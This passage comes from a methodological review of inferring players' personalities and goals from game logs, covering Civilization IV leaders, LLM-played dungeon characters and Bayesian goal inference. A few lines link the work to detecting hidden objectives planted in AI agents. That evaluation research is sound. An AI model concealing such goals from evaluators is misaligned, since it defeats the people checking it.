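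In Fallout 3, the number of significant correlations is almost exactly what chance would produce. Spronck and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted neuroticism from 23 game variables with an R² of 1.000. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a formula accounts for, so 1.000 is a perfect fit. But with 36 people, 23 columns of random numbers would reach an R² of about 0.66 on average, and picking the best 23 out of 192 would push it much higher. The researchers didn't test the formula on anyone else. They concede that their correlations probably overfit the data, meaning that the correlations reflect accidents of this sample, but they still conclude that game observations can yield a valid personality profile.

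The Battlefield 3 data have far more significant correlations than chance would produce, so some of these links are probably real. But the correlations are tiny. Only four of the 311 exceeded 0.1, and with 6,373 people even a correlation of 0.025 is significant. Using only a variable that correlates 0.1 with conscientiousness, you would correctly pick the more conscientious of two players about 53% of the time.

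Age could explain much of what remains. In the Battlefield data, it correlated with all five traits, at strengths from 0.07 to 0.20, and with 151 of the 173 game variables, in some cases above 0.30. If age correlates 0.20 with a trait and 0.30 with a habit of play, the trait and the habit will correlate 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 even when neither affects the other. Many of the links between traits and play are about that size. For instance, conscientious players acted more slowly, but older players were both slower and more conscientious. *Past Our Prime*, a later study of 10,416 Battlefield 3 players by Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues, found that age correlated strongly with how people started out and with how their style changed. An analyst should at least compare players of the same age before attributing a difference to personality.

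### Do the results repeat?

Spronck and colleagues compared results from Fallout 3 with those from Neverwinter Nights and from a repetition of the earlier experiment on another 40 people, which they attribute to van Lankveld's doctoral thesis. They report three recurring patterns: open players explore fast, agreeable players choose friendly dialogue, and neurotic players take long to finish. The neuroticism pattern is the most convincing, since it appeared in the same form in both games. The agreeableness pattern was less clear in Fallout 3, which offered few friendly lines to choose. The openness results differ between the games, because open players moved around more in Fallout 3 and less in Neverwinter Nights. Both can count as fast exploration, but a program trained to predict openness from movement in one game would get it backwards in the other.

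Even studies of the same set of players can differ on which personality trait is most closely tied to play. Researchers built a western-style town in the engine of Fallout: New Vegas and had people play there for an hour in a laboratory. In *Modeling Individual Differences in Game Behavior using HMM* (2018), Sara Bunian and colleagues analyzed 66 of these players with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a player moves between unobserved states that make some actions more likely than others. In *Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression* (2023), Habibi, Pfau and Seif El-Nasr applied a different method to 62 players from the same project. They predicted openness best from actions. According to the review in their paper, Bunian and colleagues had found conscientiousness to be the most informative trait, and a third group, which looked for common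 sequences of actions, had its best result with agreeableness.

Habibi and colleagues did test on unseen players, and their R² for openness was 0.33. On unseen players, R² compares the squared errors with those from always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model ÷ squared errors of guessing the average)

So the model removed a third of the squared error. But a fifth of 62 players is only 12 or 13 people, and a few unusual ones could change the figure a lot. The project also used seven questionnaires with many scales, and the researchers left the weak results out of their tables. Agreeableness is the only other one of the five main traits in those tables, with an R² of 0.16 from dialogue choices. The researchers acknowledge that so many predictions were bound to produce some chance findings and that a larger sample could disprove their results.

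A larger sample doesn't fix a circular test. In 2011 Yee and colleagues predicted the personality of 1,040 World of Warcraft players from features chosen because they correlated most with personality. Habibi and colleagues object that this is a poor indicator of how well personality can be predicted. Features chosen this way will appear to predict well for the players used to choose them, so they must be chosen using only the training data. Shen, Brdiczka and colleagues, in *Inferring Personality of Online Gamers by Fusing Multiple-View Predictions*, also studied 1,040 World of Warcraft players and combined behavior with text and social networks. These additions might improve the predictions, but they make it harder to tell how much the play itself contributed.

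In more recent studies, researchers survey the same people repeatedly to see whether a player's answers and behavior change together. *Open Play* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2025) provides play records from about 2,000 people on Nintendo Switch, Steam and Xbox, along with measures of motivation, well-being and cognitive ability. The 30-day study by Ballou and colleagues in the first section used part of these data and found at most weak links between satisfied needs and later play.

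Those links are small, which matters for prediction. On an average day, a participant had about a 52% chance of playing in the next 24 hours. After a session that satisfied the player's needs by one point more than usual on a seven-point scale, the estimate rises to about 53%, and the data are compatible with no change. In PowerWash Simulator, a rise from the bottom to the top of a ten-point scale was associated with a session about six minutes longer, again compatible with no change. The next session also came almost four hours sooner, but players' ratings typically varied by less than a point. Ballou and colleagues cite an earlier study of two other games in which need satisfaction and playtime over two weeks correlated at 0.07.

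This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.6 in The Division, though the studies measured different things. Melhart and colleagues compared different people, using totals from up to two years of play in one game. Ballou and colleagues mostly compared the same person on different days, and looked only at whether, when and how long that person played. People who stay with a game for years may feel more competent than those who don't, even if one good evening doesn't bring anyone back sooner. Still, the Division result needs to be replicated in another game, with playtime alone as a baseline, before anyone relies on it. The Open Play records can't be used for this, because they show which games people played (on Xbox only their genres) and for how long, but not which missions they finished or whom they attacked. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* also describes validated player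 modeling as one of the less established parts of the field.

### What agreement with a questionnaire shows

All of these studies treat questionnaire answers as the truth and judge the logs against them. But people aren't very accurate even about simple facts. Self-reported and logged playtime correlated at only 0.28 among Ballou and colleagues' participants. Some of the gap comes from the logs, which missed PlayStation games and many games on Nintendo's console, but the same people are unlikely to be much more reliable about why they played.

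Noise in the answers also makes real links look weaker. The usual correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the log measure)

Ballou and colleagues' three-item measure of need satisfaction in games had a reliability of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the play log contained no errors, a true correlation of 0.30 would therefore appear as 0.24. So a weak correlation doesn't always mean the method is flawed, but noise of this size can't reduce a strong correlation to 0.04.

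Other errors can make the agreement too high, especially when a questionnaire asks about behavior, as some of Yee's items do. Lu and colleagues compared a language model's assessment of players' style in a shooting game with the players' own descriptions. One questionnaire item asks whether the player tends to push forward and attack rather than stay in a safe zone. Researchers can answer that from the game log alone. Another asks whether the player gets hit mostly because of slow reactions, which the player may not know. The players completed the questionnaire before they saw the model's assessment, so the assessment couldn't influence their answers.

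Green, Khalifa and Charity (2022), in *Predicting Personas Using Mechanic Frequencies and Game State Traces*, compared two ways of defining a player's style. They computed one by measuring how often the player chose the same action as each of a set of artificial players, each with its own way of playing. They got the other by asking the players. Their programs predict the computed style with high accuracy but "utterly fail" to predict the style that players ascribed to themselves. Green and colleagues take this as an argument for defining styles by computation, and it may be one if the aim is to describe behavior. But the computed style is itself a function of what the player did, so it's not very surprising that a program can recover it from the player's actions.

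Inferred motives are harder to check than inferred styles, because a log can't show whether the program or the player is right. Suppose a program infers from Mara's play records that she plays for company, but Mara says she plays for the challenge. The program may be wrong, or Mara may not know her own motive, or she may prefer to see herself as someone who likes a challenge. She may also have meant this week, while the program used a year of records. Even if the two agree, both could be wrong, for example because everyone who plays in groups, for whatever reason, gets used to saying that they play for company. An evaluator who checks guesses about an AI agent's goal against the agent's own explanation has the same difficulty. To find out how often a method is right about preferences, researchers need players whose preferences they already know.

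## Checking the methods on artificial players whose preferences are known

Artificial players can fill this need. A programmer who builds a computer opponent that prefers gold to science has to write that preference down, so anyone who guesses it from the opponent's play can check the guess against what the programmer wrote. A planted goal is a goal that researchers give an artificial player or model so that such guesses can be checked. They can write it into a game character's code, or into a language model's prompt by describing a character for the model to play. Unlike Mara, an artificial player doesn't fill in a questionnaire, so researchers don't have to worry that faulty memory or vanity will distort the answers. An artificial player can also play thousands of games.

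Researchers know for certain only the number in the code or the sentence in the prompt that is meant to set an artificial player's preference. They still have to check whether the player acts on it.

### Six leaders in Civilization IV

In Civilization IV, a strategy game of up to 460 turns, each player builds up a civilization under a historical leader. The game's files give every computer-controlled leader a level of aggression from 1 to 5, as well as preferences for things like culture or gold. Spronck and den Teuling chose six leaders who each have one strong preference (coded as 5) and one weak one (coded as 2):

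| Leader | Aggression | Strong preference | Weak preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 5 | military | growth |
| Hatshepsut | 3 | culture | religion |
| Louis XIV | 3 | culture | military |
| Mansa Musa | 1 | gold | religion |
| Napoleon | 4 | military | gold |
| Tokugawa | 4 | science | military |

Each leader played 40 duels against the others. After every turn the researchers recorded 25 basic features, such as land, wealth and number of cities, and over 100 comparisons with the opponent or with earlier turns. They dropped the first 100 turns of each game, which look much the same whoever is playing, and kept almost 55,000 records. They then trained seven classifiers, one for each preference, using support vector machines like those in the Division study.

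The first test used ten new games per leader, and the second used games by six other leaders. The standard to beat was the frequency baseline, with the most common answer taken from the test set. Machado (2013), in *Uma metodologia para modelagem de jogadores baseada em aprendizado de máquina*, a master's thesis that reused the data, lists exact results for every preference except aggression:

| Preference | Same leaders | Baseline | New leaders | Baseline |
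|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 78.9% | 65.9% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Gold | 74.6% | 66.5% | 38.6% | 69.9% |
| Growth | 83.5% | 82.3% | 30.8% | 69.5% |
| Military | 61.0% | 35.3% | 34.6% | 66.6% |
| Religion | 79.0% | 64.7% | 59.0% | 83.2% |
| Science | 88.4% | 85.3% | 71.0% | 83.0% |

The classifiers beat the baseline for all seven preferences on new games by the same leaders, though only marginally for growth and science. On games by new leaders, they did worse than the baseline for all seven.

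The failures on culture and growth look worse than they are. None of the new leaders has a preference for culture, so always guessing "none" is right every time and no method could beat it. Four of the six new leaders have a preference for growth, which was much rarer among the original leaders. The baseline uses the most common answer in the test set, which the classifiers couldn't know. Always giving the most common answer from the training games would have scored 30.5% on growth, almost the same as the classifier. This doesn't explain the results for gold, religion and science, where "none" was the most common answer in both sets. On those preferences, the classifiers did worse than someone who always said "none" without looking at the game.

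### Recognizing the leader instead of the preference

The training data had 55,000 records but only six sets of preferences. A model can therefore predict Mansa Musa's preference for gold correctly from any habit that identifies him, even one unrelated to money. Testing the model on new games by Mansa Musa can't reveal this shortcut, because he has the same habit in them.

Spronck and den Teuling suspected something like this, so they trained another classifier to identify the leader. It recognized Alexander and Mansa Musa well. It often confused Hatshepsut with Louis XIV, who both favor culture, and often mistook Napoleon for Alexander, also an aggressive general. They concluded that their approach recognizes play styles better than exact preferences.

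A leader's playing style is a poor guide to its coded preferences in this game, because most of the style comes from special code written for each leader. Cyrus and Washington, two of the new leaders, both have a strong preference for the military and a weak one for growth, and their aggression differs by one point. Yet the classifier found Cyrus similar to Napoleon and classified Washington as Mansa Musa, who has no military preference. According to Spronck and den Teuling, Washington does play peacefully and focuses on the economy. So the classifier described his play correctly, but inferring his coded preferences from that play would have given the wrong answer.

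Tokugawa is a similar case. He is the only one of the original six with a preference for science, but he refuses to make deals with other players and so tends to do badly at research. When the classifier misjudged him, it mostly took him for Alexander or Napoleon. Spronck and den Teuling explain that he needs the high value for science because his isolation would otherwise leave him far behind. It's debatable whether Tokugawa "wants" science the way Mansa Musa wants gold, because the value in his file, though known with certainty, is partly there to offset a handicap.

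The researchers also tested the classifiers on two people. For a novice who played two games, the classifiers did worse than the baseline on every preference. For an experienced player who played four, they reached 92% for culture (baseline 51%) and 81% for gold (baseline 56%), and roughly matched the baseline for growth, military and religion. These figures are less reliable than those for the computer leaders because no file lists a person's preferences. The researchers instead converted the players' own comments into numbers, and they had asked the experienced player to keep to one focus per game, as a computer leader would. That player's 509 records also come from only four games.

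They add that when the classifiers got a person's preference wrong, the guess was off by only one step in 60% to 80% of cases, counting only preferences with more than two possible values. Random errors could produce a similar figure. If a preference can be 0, 2 or 5 and all three are equally common, random errors will be off by one step two-thirds of the time.

### A simpler question and a perfect score

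Machado made the task easier by asking only whether a leader had a given preference at all. The thesis compares four methods, including the support vector machine. In games played by the original six leaders, three of the four methods were always right about both the military and religion preferences.

These perfect scores came from two features that exist only once a match is over, one of which is the result, so a game could not use them to adapt during play. The two scores also amount to a single finding. In Machado's breakdown of the earlier test set, the 6,337 records from leaders without a military preference and the 6,337 from leaders with a religious one come from the same two leaders, Hatshepsut and Mansa Musa. No amount of data from these six leaders could therefore separate a preference for religion from the lack of a military preference.

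For the other four preferences, the best method beat the baseline by six points on culture and by less than three on gold, growth and science.

Machado then removed the two end-of-match features and tested three of the methods on the new leaders. None beat the baseline on any preference. AdaBoost, the most accurate, tied with the baseline on military, religion and science, apparently because it had learned to give the same answer every time. The thesis presents AdaBoost's 66.6% on military as a 92.5% improvement on the earlier classifier's 34.6%, which is arithmetically correct, but a program that ignored its input could have got the same score.

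Another method, JRip, produces rules that people can read. One rule classifies a leader as preferring science if they have eight cities, lead their opponent by three cities, and have a running war total of exactly 77. The rule was correct for all 182 records it covered. But the war total would stay at 77 through a long peace, so those records may well come from a single match that JRip had in effect memorized.

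Seven volunteers then played a match each and reported their preferences. Some of the methods reached accuracies above 60% for most preferences, as stated in the abstract, but religion was the only preference for which any method beat the baseline (60.7% against 53.5%). For science, the best method was right 89.7% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have been right 98.4% of the time. Even the result for religion depended on the three experienced players. For the four beginners, the same method scored 35.1%, against a baseline of 64.9%.

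### Thirty-six characters for a language model

Language models let researchers give artificial players many more combinations of preferences, because each combination only requires a new prompt. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, explore a dungeon described in text. In each session the model played one of 36 characters, each with one of four motives (wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks. These outlooks are the "alignments" from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic.

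The 2025 version of the study used 19,413 sessions. Programs given only totals identified about 10% of the characters correctly, where chance is 1 in 36, or 2.8%. Neural networks given the decisions in order identified about 23%. They got the motive right 75% of the time (chance 25%) and the moral alignment 30% of the time (chance 11%). If the two kinds of error are independent, both answers will be right in 0.75 × 0.30 = 22.5% of sessions, which is consistent with the 23% observed.

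The gain from 10% to 23% may not be entirely due to the order of events. In a later version of the paper, the result for totals comes from a 25-room dungeon, while the improvements to the networks come from a 100-room dungeon, where sessions were almost three times as long. The networks were also given descriptions of the rooms and actions. A basic network given sequences scored 2.8%, no better than guessing, until the researchers changed how it summarized a session.

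Starace and Soule also reported 42% accuracy on a subset of 16 profiles and 25% on a subset of 20. It would be a mistake to compare these with the 1-in-36 chance level of the full set, because guessing is easier when there are fewer options:

| Profiles to choose from | Accuracy | Chance | Accuracy ÷ chance | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 23% | 2.8% | 8.3 | 21% |
| 20 | 25% | 5% | 5 | 21% |
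| 16 | 42% | 6.25% | 6.7 | 38% |

The last column is (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. It's more useful for comparing the sets than the multiple of chance, because a perfect classifier would score 36 times chance on the full set but only 16 times chance on the smallest. By this measure, the program did no better on the 20 profiles than on all 36, but clearly better on the 16.

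In the final version of the paper, published in a machine learning journal (Starace and Soule, 2026), 81% of the rooms contain a moral dilemma, up from 30%, and the model generates a question about the room before each action. Accuracy rose to between 98% and 100% for motives but reached only 34% for moral alignment. An earlier draft reported 49% for alignment and attributed this to a training schedule that moves from easy distinctions to hard ones, but in the final version that schedule doesn't help. Accuracy for "true neutral" characters also changed from 1% to 34% between the two versions, so claims about which alignments are hardest to infer need more evidence.

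The overall difference between motives and moral alignments was large in every version. Starace and Soule attribute this to people of different outlooks doing the same good deeds. One character frees a captive out of compassion, another out of duty, and a third because a rule requires it. Fewer outlooks lead to betrayal, and the program did identify evil characters more often than good ones (43% against 30.5%).

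### Did the models play their parts?

A prompt can tell a model to be evil, but the model may not comply. To check this, Starace and Soule gave points for each choice according to how well it suited the character. These are the points for taking or leaving two of the items in the dungeon:

| Motive | Golden Idol: take / leave | Wheel of Time: take / leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 10 / 0 | 7 / 3 |
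| Safety | 1 / 9 | 2 / 8 |
| Wanderlust | 4 / 6 | 9 / 1 |
| Speed | 0 / 10 | 4 / 6 |

A session's consistency score is the number of points earned divided by the most the character could have earned. If a wanderlust character takes both items, it gets 4 + 9 = 13 of 15 possible points, or 87%. A wealth character that does the same gets 100%. Safety and speed characters each get 100% for leaving both items. So a high score on these two items shows that the behavior fits the assigned motive, but it may fit another motive just as well.

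The scoring can also be questionable. Starace and Soule describe the Wheel of Time, which takes five turns off the count, as attractive to characters who want speed, but those characters get more points for leaving it.

The final version of the study kept only sessions with a consistency score of at least 70%. This is a sensible way to remove sessions in which the model didn't follow its assigned profile, but it also makes classification easier, because it selects for the choices the classifier needs to recognize that profile. An analyst studying an unknown player can't apply the same filter, because calculating the score requires knowing the player's profile.

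Evil characters are a particular worry because developers train language models to avoid harmful behavior. *Too Good to be Bad*, a 2025 paper, describes how language models fail to role-play villains. Starace and Soule consider whether their classifier recognized evil characters by signs of reluctance rather than by evil conduct. They argue that the filter would have removed such sessions. But a model can choose the cruel option and still word its question uneasily, and the classifier takes the questions as input. Starace and Soule accept that only repeating the study with models that have had less safety training could settle this.

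Motives may also have been easier for the program to infer than alignments partly because the motive prompts spelled out what to do. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a paper about AI personas in clinical decisions, cites earlier work in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behavior than the assigned persona did. The persona effects that held up across stories came from descriptions whose words correspond to actions. In the dungeon, the wealth prompt includes "If it has value, you must have it", which is almost an instruction to take the idol. The moral alignment prompt names the alignment and refers to the rulebook for its definition.

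### The same character played by another model

Starace and Soule next had three other language models play the 36 characters, and applied the classifiers without retraining them:

| Model playing | Moral alignment (chance 11%) | Motive (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 34% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 22% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11% | 64% |

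The paper describes alignment accuracy as falling to chance for all three models. That is too pessimistic for Qwen and Mistral, because guessing would rarely get above 13% with 1,080 sessions from each. It is right for the larger Llama model, because the classifier labeled 99% of that model's characters lawful good.

The average accuracy for motives is also less reassuring when broken down by motive. The classifier recognized nearly all wealth characters but only 6% to 21% of safety characters, depending on the model. The high figure for wealth is weak evidence without a count of how many other characters were mislabeled as wealth characters, because a classifier that assigned that label too often would also score well on it.

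A language model acting as judge rated the larger Llama model among the best at staying in character, although it judged only 12 examples per model. The larger Llama model differed most in how it talked, with questions averaging 40 words, compared with 14 for the model used in training. So the classifiers had learned what a wealth or safety character looks like when one particular model plays it.

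Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, found something similar on a simulated social network where several language models played characters based on real accounts. A program could identify the model from the words in the posts 92% of the time, and the character 33% of the time. There were many more characters than models, so 33% is still 14 times chance. But anyone who trains a classifier on characters should check that it hasn't learned to recognize the models instead.

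### Keeping whole agents out of training

What an accuracy figure measures depends on how researchers split their data into training and test sets. If they split it by turn, turn 250 of a match may end up in the training set and turn 251 in the test set. The two turns are almost identical, so the program can do well by memorizing. Splitting by match, as Spronck and den Teuling did in their first test, prevents this, but the program can still recognize a player from its training data. To test whether a method can infer the preferences of an agent it hasn't seen, researchers have to keep everything that agent did out of the training set. With language models, they should also hold out whole models, because 36 characters played by one model are in some ways the same player.

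Predictions don't always fail for agents held out of training. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians with known preferences and known beliefs about which of 24 places were open. Each pedestrian walked to one of the places. The researchers' program predicted the destinations of new pedestrians about as well as those of familiar ones. It had two advantages over the Civilization classifiers. It saw ten earlier trips by the same pedestrian before predicting, while the classifiers judged each turn separately. Also, all the pedestrians chose their destinations by the same rule, so a new one differed only in preferences and beliefs. Each Civilization leader had its own special code.

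A test on new agents needs many agents. Suppose a method makes one yes-or-no judgment about each of six new leaders and gets all six right. The 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 54% to 100%, so the method might be barely better than a coin toss. Recording 3,000 turns per leader instead of 300 would hardly help, because all of a leader's turns have the same correct answer.

Researchers should also report the frequency baseline next to every accuracy figure, and say whether they took the most common answer from the training set or the test set. When one answer is much more common than the others, it helps to report balanced accuracy too:

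balanced accuracy = (share of "yes" cases identified + share of "no" cases identified) ÷ 2

If one leader in six likes science, a program that always predicts "no" is 83% accurate, even though it never identifies a leader who likes science. Balanced accuracy shows this failure because it averages the program's accuracy on leaders who like science (0%) and on those who don't (100%), giving 50%.

None of these studies shows what happens when a player has a goal that isn't on the list. Spronck and den Teuling chose their new leaders so that each preference value had already occurred in training. Starace and Soule's program could only output profiles it was trained on. Researchers could test this by training the program on wealth, safety and wanderlust, then showing it characters who want speed. It would have to output one of the three trained profiles, perhaps safety, since characters who want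 safety and characters who want speed both leave the idol behind. The researchers could then check whether the program is at least less confident than usual, and whether they could train it to answer "none of these".

This test matters for AI agents because nobody can list in advance every goal an agent might have. If an evaluator develops a method on language models trained to have five hidden objectives, we can't tell from its accuracy on those five whether it would detect a sixth.

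## Inferring a goal from a model of how the player decides

The classifiers in the last two sections learned from examples which behavior goes with which answer. With a second family of methods, the analyst assumes a model of how goals lead to actions and uses it to infer the goal from the actions. These methods don't need examples of players with each goal. For example, an analyst who can write down what a speed-seeker values can consider speed as an explanation even if the training data contain no speed-seekers.

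### One detour to a chest

Suppose a player on the way to the exit leaves the path to open a chest. The analyst is considering two goals, collecting loot and finishing quickly, and wants the probability of each given the detour. It's easier to work out the reverse, the probability of the detour given each goal. Bayes's rule connects the two:

P(g | s, a) = P(a | s, g) × P(g) ÷ Σ P(a | s, g′) × P(g′)

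Here s is the situation, a is the action and g is a goal. P(g), the prior, is the probability the analyst gave the goal before seeing the action. P(a | s, g), the likelihood, is the probability that a player with goal g would take action a in situation s. Dividing by the sum over every goal g′ under consideration makes the goals' probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood has to come from a theory of how players choose. If the analyst assumes that players always take the best action, a single slip rules out the true goal for good. A common alternative is the noisy-choice rule, P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(βQ_g(s, a)), or written out in full:

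P(a | s, g) = exp(βQ_g(s, a)) ÷ Σ exp(βQ_g(s, a′))

Q_g(s, a) is how much a player with goal g gains by taking action a in situation s and playing well from then on. The sum runs over all available actions a′, and exp(x) means e to the power x, with e about 2.718. The number β says how reliably the player picks the better action. At β = 0 the player chooses at random, and as β grows the player almost always chooses the best action. (*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) has a minus sign before β, because its Q is a cost.)

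Say the detour is worth 2 to a loot-seeker and −1 to a speed-seeker, and the direct path is worth 0 to both. With β = 1:

| Goal | exp(value of detour) | exp(value of direct path) | Probability of detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loot | 7.39 | 1 | 7.39 ÷ 8.39 = 0.88 |
| Speed | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 ÷ 1.37 = 0.27 |

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of loot-seeking is now 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. After three such detours, the likelihoods are 0.88³ and 0.27³, and the probability rises to 97%.

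The prior matters too. If only one player in ten seeks loot, one detour raises the probability to 27%, and three raise it to 80%.

With these values, the analyst would learn more from seeing the player walk past the chest than from seeing the player open it. A loot-seeker walks past only 12% of the time and a speed-seeker 73%, so if the two goals started out equally likely, the probability of loot-seeking would fall from 50% to 14%. This is another reason to log the opportunities that players pass up.

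### How competent is the player?

Now let β be 0.1, so the player hardly notices which option is better. A loot-seeker takes the detour 55% of the time and a speed-seeker 47.5%. One detour raises the probability of loot-seeking from 50% to only 54%, and it would take about 24 detours to reach 97%. The inferred probability therefore depends on how competent the observer assumes the player is.

An analyst could estimate β from choices where the goal is known, for example in a tutorial that tells players to reach the exit as fast as they can. But that estimate may not hold for other choices, because a player who is good at finding exits may still be bad at judging what a chest is worth.

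Using a single β also assumes that mistakes are independent, and many aren't. A speed-seeker who wrongly thinks the detour is a shortcut will take it every time, so the second and third detours add much less evidence than the multiplication suggests. One remedy is to model the player's beliefs as well. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, players choose by the value of each action in the situation they believe they are in, and the observer infers goal and beliefs together. This allows for more kinds of mistake, but it also allows more explanations of the same behavior, since a speed-seeker who mistakes the detour for a shortcut can take the same route as a loot-seeker who knows it is longer.

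### From two goals to any reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general form of this reasoning. Instead of comparing two goals, the program looks for a reward function that explains the play, often a weighted sum of features such as treasure collected, monsters killed and time spent. A typical program works like this:

1. It starts with a guess at the weights.
2. It works out how a player with those weights would act.
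3. It compares this with the recorded play.
4. It changes the weights to make the record more probable, and repeats steps 2 to 4.

A case with one unknown weight can be solved by hand. Suppose a detour costs 1 point's worth of time and the chest is worth an unknown w. Under the noisy-choice rule, the odds of taking the detour are exp(β(w − 1)) to 1. If a player takes three of four such detours, the observed odds are 3 to 1, so the best estimate is

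w = 1 + ln 3 ÷ β

With β = 1, the chest is worth 2.1 points to the player. With β = 0.1, it is worth 12. The same four choices produce both estimates. (Even with a fixed β, several reward functions may explain the play equally well, as proofs in the next section show.)

*Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018) applies inverse reinforcement learning to logs from World of Warcraft and treats five motivations as parts of the reward. The logs are largely sequences of locations, so the paper has to define the motivations by where players go. "Competition", for example, depends on whether a player joins the battlegrounds or arenas where people fight each other. A large weight on competition would show that a player keeps choosing these places, but Mara would also get a large weight if Tomas liked arenas.

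### Artificial players with different utilities

Designers can also start with goals and build an artificial player, which game researchers call a procedural persona, for each one. *Evolving Models of Player Decision Making* (Holmgård, Liapis and colleagues, 2016) presents five personas for MiniDungeons, a small game in which a hero crosses a 12-by-12 grid with monsters, potions and treasure. A utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does, defines each persona. All five lose a little for every move and gain 0.5 for reaching the exit. The Treasure Collector also gains up to 1 for treasure and the Monster Killer up to 1 for kills, so killing three of eight monsters adds 0.375 to the Monster Killer's score and nothing to the Treasure Collector's. The Survivalist loses 1 for dying, the Runner loses twice as much as the others for each move, and the fifth persona is scored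 only on its moves and reaching the exit.

A small neural network controls each persona. It receives the hero's health and the distances to the exit and to the nearest monster, treasure and potion, so it can't plan beyond the next object. The researchers started with random networks. In each of 100 generations, they kept the networks that earned the most utility and altered them slightly at random.

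They then compared the personas with 380 records of play, from 38 people who each played ten levels. For every move in a record, they put the persona in the same situation and checked whether it would make the same move. The best-matching persona agreed with the player on 75% of moves. "Clones", which the researchers evolved to copy a particular person's moves, agreed on 77%. So personas based on the designers' ideas did almost as well as copies based on data. But the comparison favored the personas, because the researchers picked the best of the five for each record after seeing that record, while they tested each clone on a level it had not trained on.

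The Treasure Collector was the best match for 326 of the 380 records, and the Runner for none. This doesn't necessarily mean that nearly everyone wanted treasure most. Holmgård and colleagues suggest that players saw little risk in collecting it, because they began each level with full health even if they had died on the last one. The result also depends on what counts as a match. When the researchers compared only the totals for a level, such as monsters fought and treasures collected, the Treasure Collector was the best match for only 221 records.

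Agreement on 75% of moves is hard to interpret on its own. In a corridor, every persona that wants to reach the far end makes the same move, so those moves raise the agreement without helping to distinguish the personas' goals. Under Bayes's rule, only moves that are more likely under some goals than others change the odds.

Different utilities don't guarantee different behavior, however. For the sequel, MiniDungeons 2, Holmgård, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Playtesting with Procedural Personas through MCTS with Evolved Heuristics*, gave the Monster Killer this utility:

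U = 0.7 × share of monsters killed + 0.3 × proximity to the exit (minus 5 if the hero is dead)

The Treasure Collector's formula is the same with treasures in place of monsters. *Playtesting* (2021) reports an experiment in which a Monster Killer, a Treasure Collector and a Completionist, who wants everything, performed the same actions. When the researchers added techniques that made the personas explore more, each persona's play matched its utility better. The three had different goals, but an observer couldn't have told them apart until they became better at pursuing those goals.

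### Players who plan only a few steps ahead

In the noisy-choice rule, players know what every action is worth but sometimes pick a worse one. People also often go wrong because they don't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) built this limited planning into the model of the player in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*.

One of their test games is a maze with three gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once. A player who wants the blue gem might use their only key on the nearest door and get stuck at the next one. The player never gets the gem, but anyone watching can see that they wanted it. Methods that assume the player's goal is always achievable can't infer that goal.

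The simulated player decides like this:

1. It draws a random search budget, the number of positions it will consider.
2. It searches from where it stands. The chance of considering a position next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ sets how random the search is.
3. When the budget runs out, it follows its unfinished plan to a promising position.
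4. At the end of the plan, or if something unexpected happens, it plans again.

The observer's program keeps several hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move and extends their plans only when necessary. Unlike standard inverse reinforcement learning, it never has to solve the whole game for every goal. In the maze, the program took about 0.9 seconds per move on average, compared with 154 seconds for the standard method.

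The two methods give different results when a player turns back. In one game, the player picked up a key, then went back for a second key needed only for the blue gem. The noisy-choice method still rated the yellow gem as the most likely goal, because it treats undoing a step as another slip. The planning method switched to the blue gem, as did people who watched the game. Across ten games, the planning method's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, and the noisy-choice method's at 0.51. The comparison used only eight people, and the researchers had designed the games to include conspicuous mistakes.

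The results on accuracy are more mixed. This table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, after a quarter and after three-quarters of the moves:

| Game (number of goals) | Limited planning | Noisy choice | Noisy choice with advance access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53% → 67% | 33% → 92% | 42% → 86% |
| Maze with gems (3) | 74% → 74% | 33% → 33% | 44% → 80% |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 78% → 91% | 42% → 56% | 73% → 96% |
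| Computer intrusion (20) | 65% → 87% | 5% → 5% | 94% → 100% |

The ordinary noisy-choice method did badly in the three larger games mainly because its calculations didn't finish. In the taxi game they did finish, and the method was clearly better than limited planning by the three-quarter mark. The last column shows a version that received the full records in advance, so it could concentrate on the positions that came up. Nobody could use this version during a live game, but it shows what noisy choice can do when computation is less of an obstacle. By the three-quarter mark, it beat limited planning in all four games. The advantages of limited planning were mostly speed and, in three of the games, better early guesses.

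The artificial players whose mistakes were used in these tests also had the same planning model and settings as the observer, so the result for real people is more informative. On records from five people, the planning method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in the spelling game, at the same three-quarter mark. The method can still work when its model of how people plan is somewhat wrong, at least in games this small and with a list of goals that includes the right one.

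### Students on Crystal Island

Most of this work needs a model of the game that a program can search. Kim, Goslen and colleagues (2023) say in *Language Model-Based Player Goal Recognition in Open-World Digital Games* that this is often impractical in open-world games. The world has too many possible states and actions, and players take inefficient routes because they're still learning about it. Researchers who study these games have mostly gone back to learning the link between actions and goals from examples.

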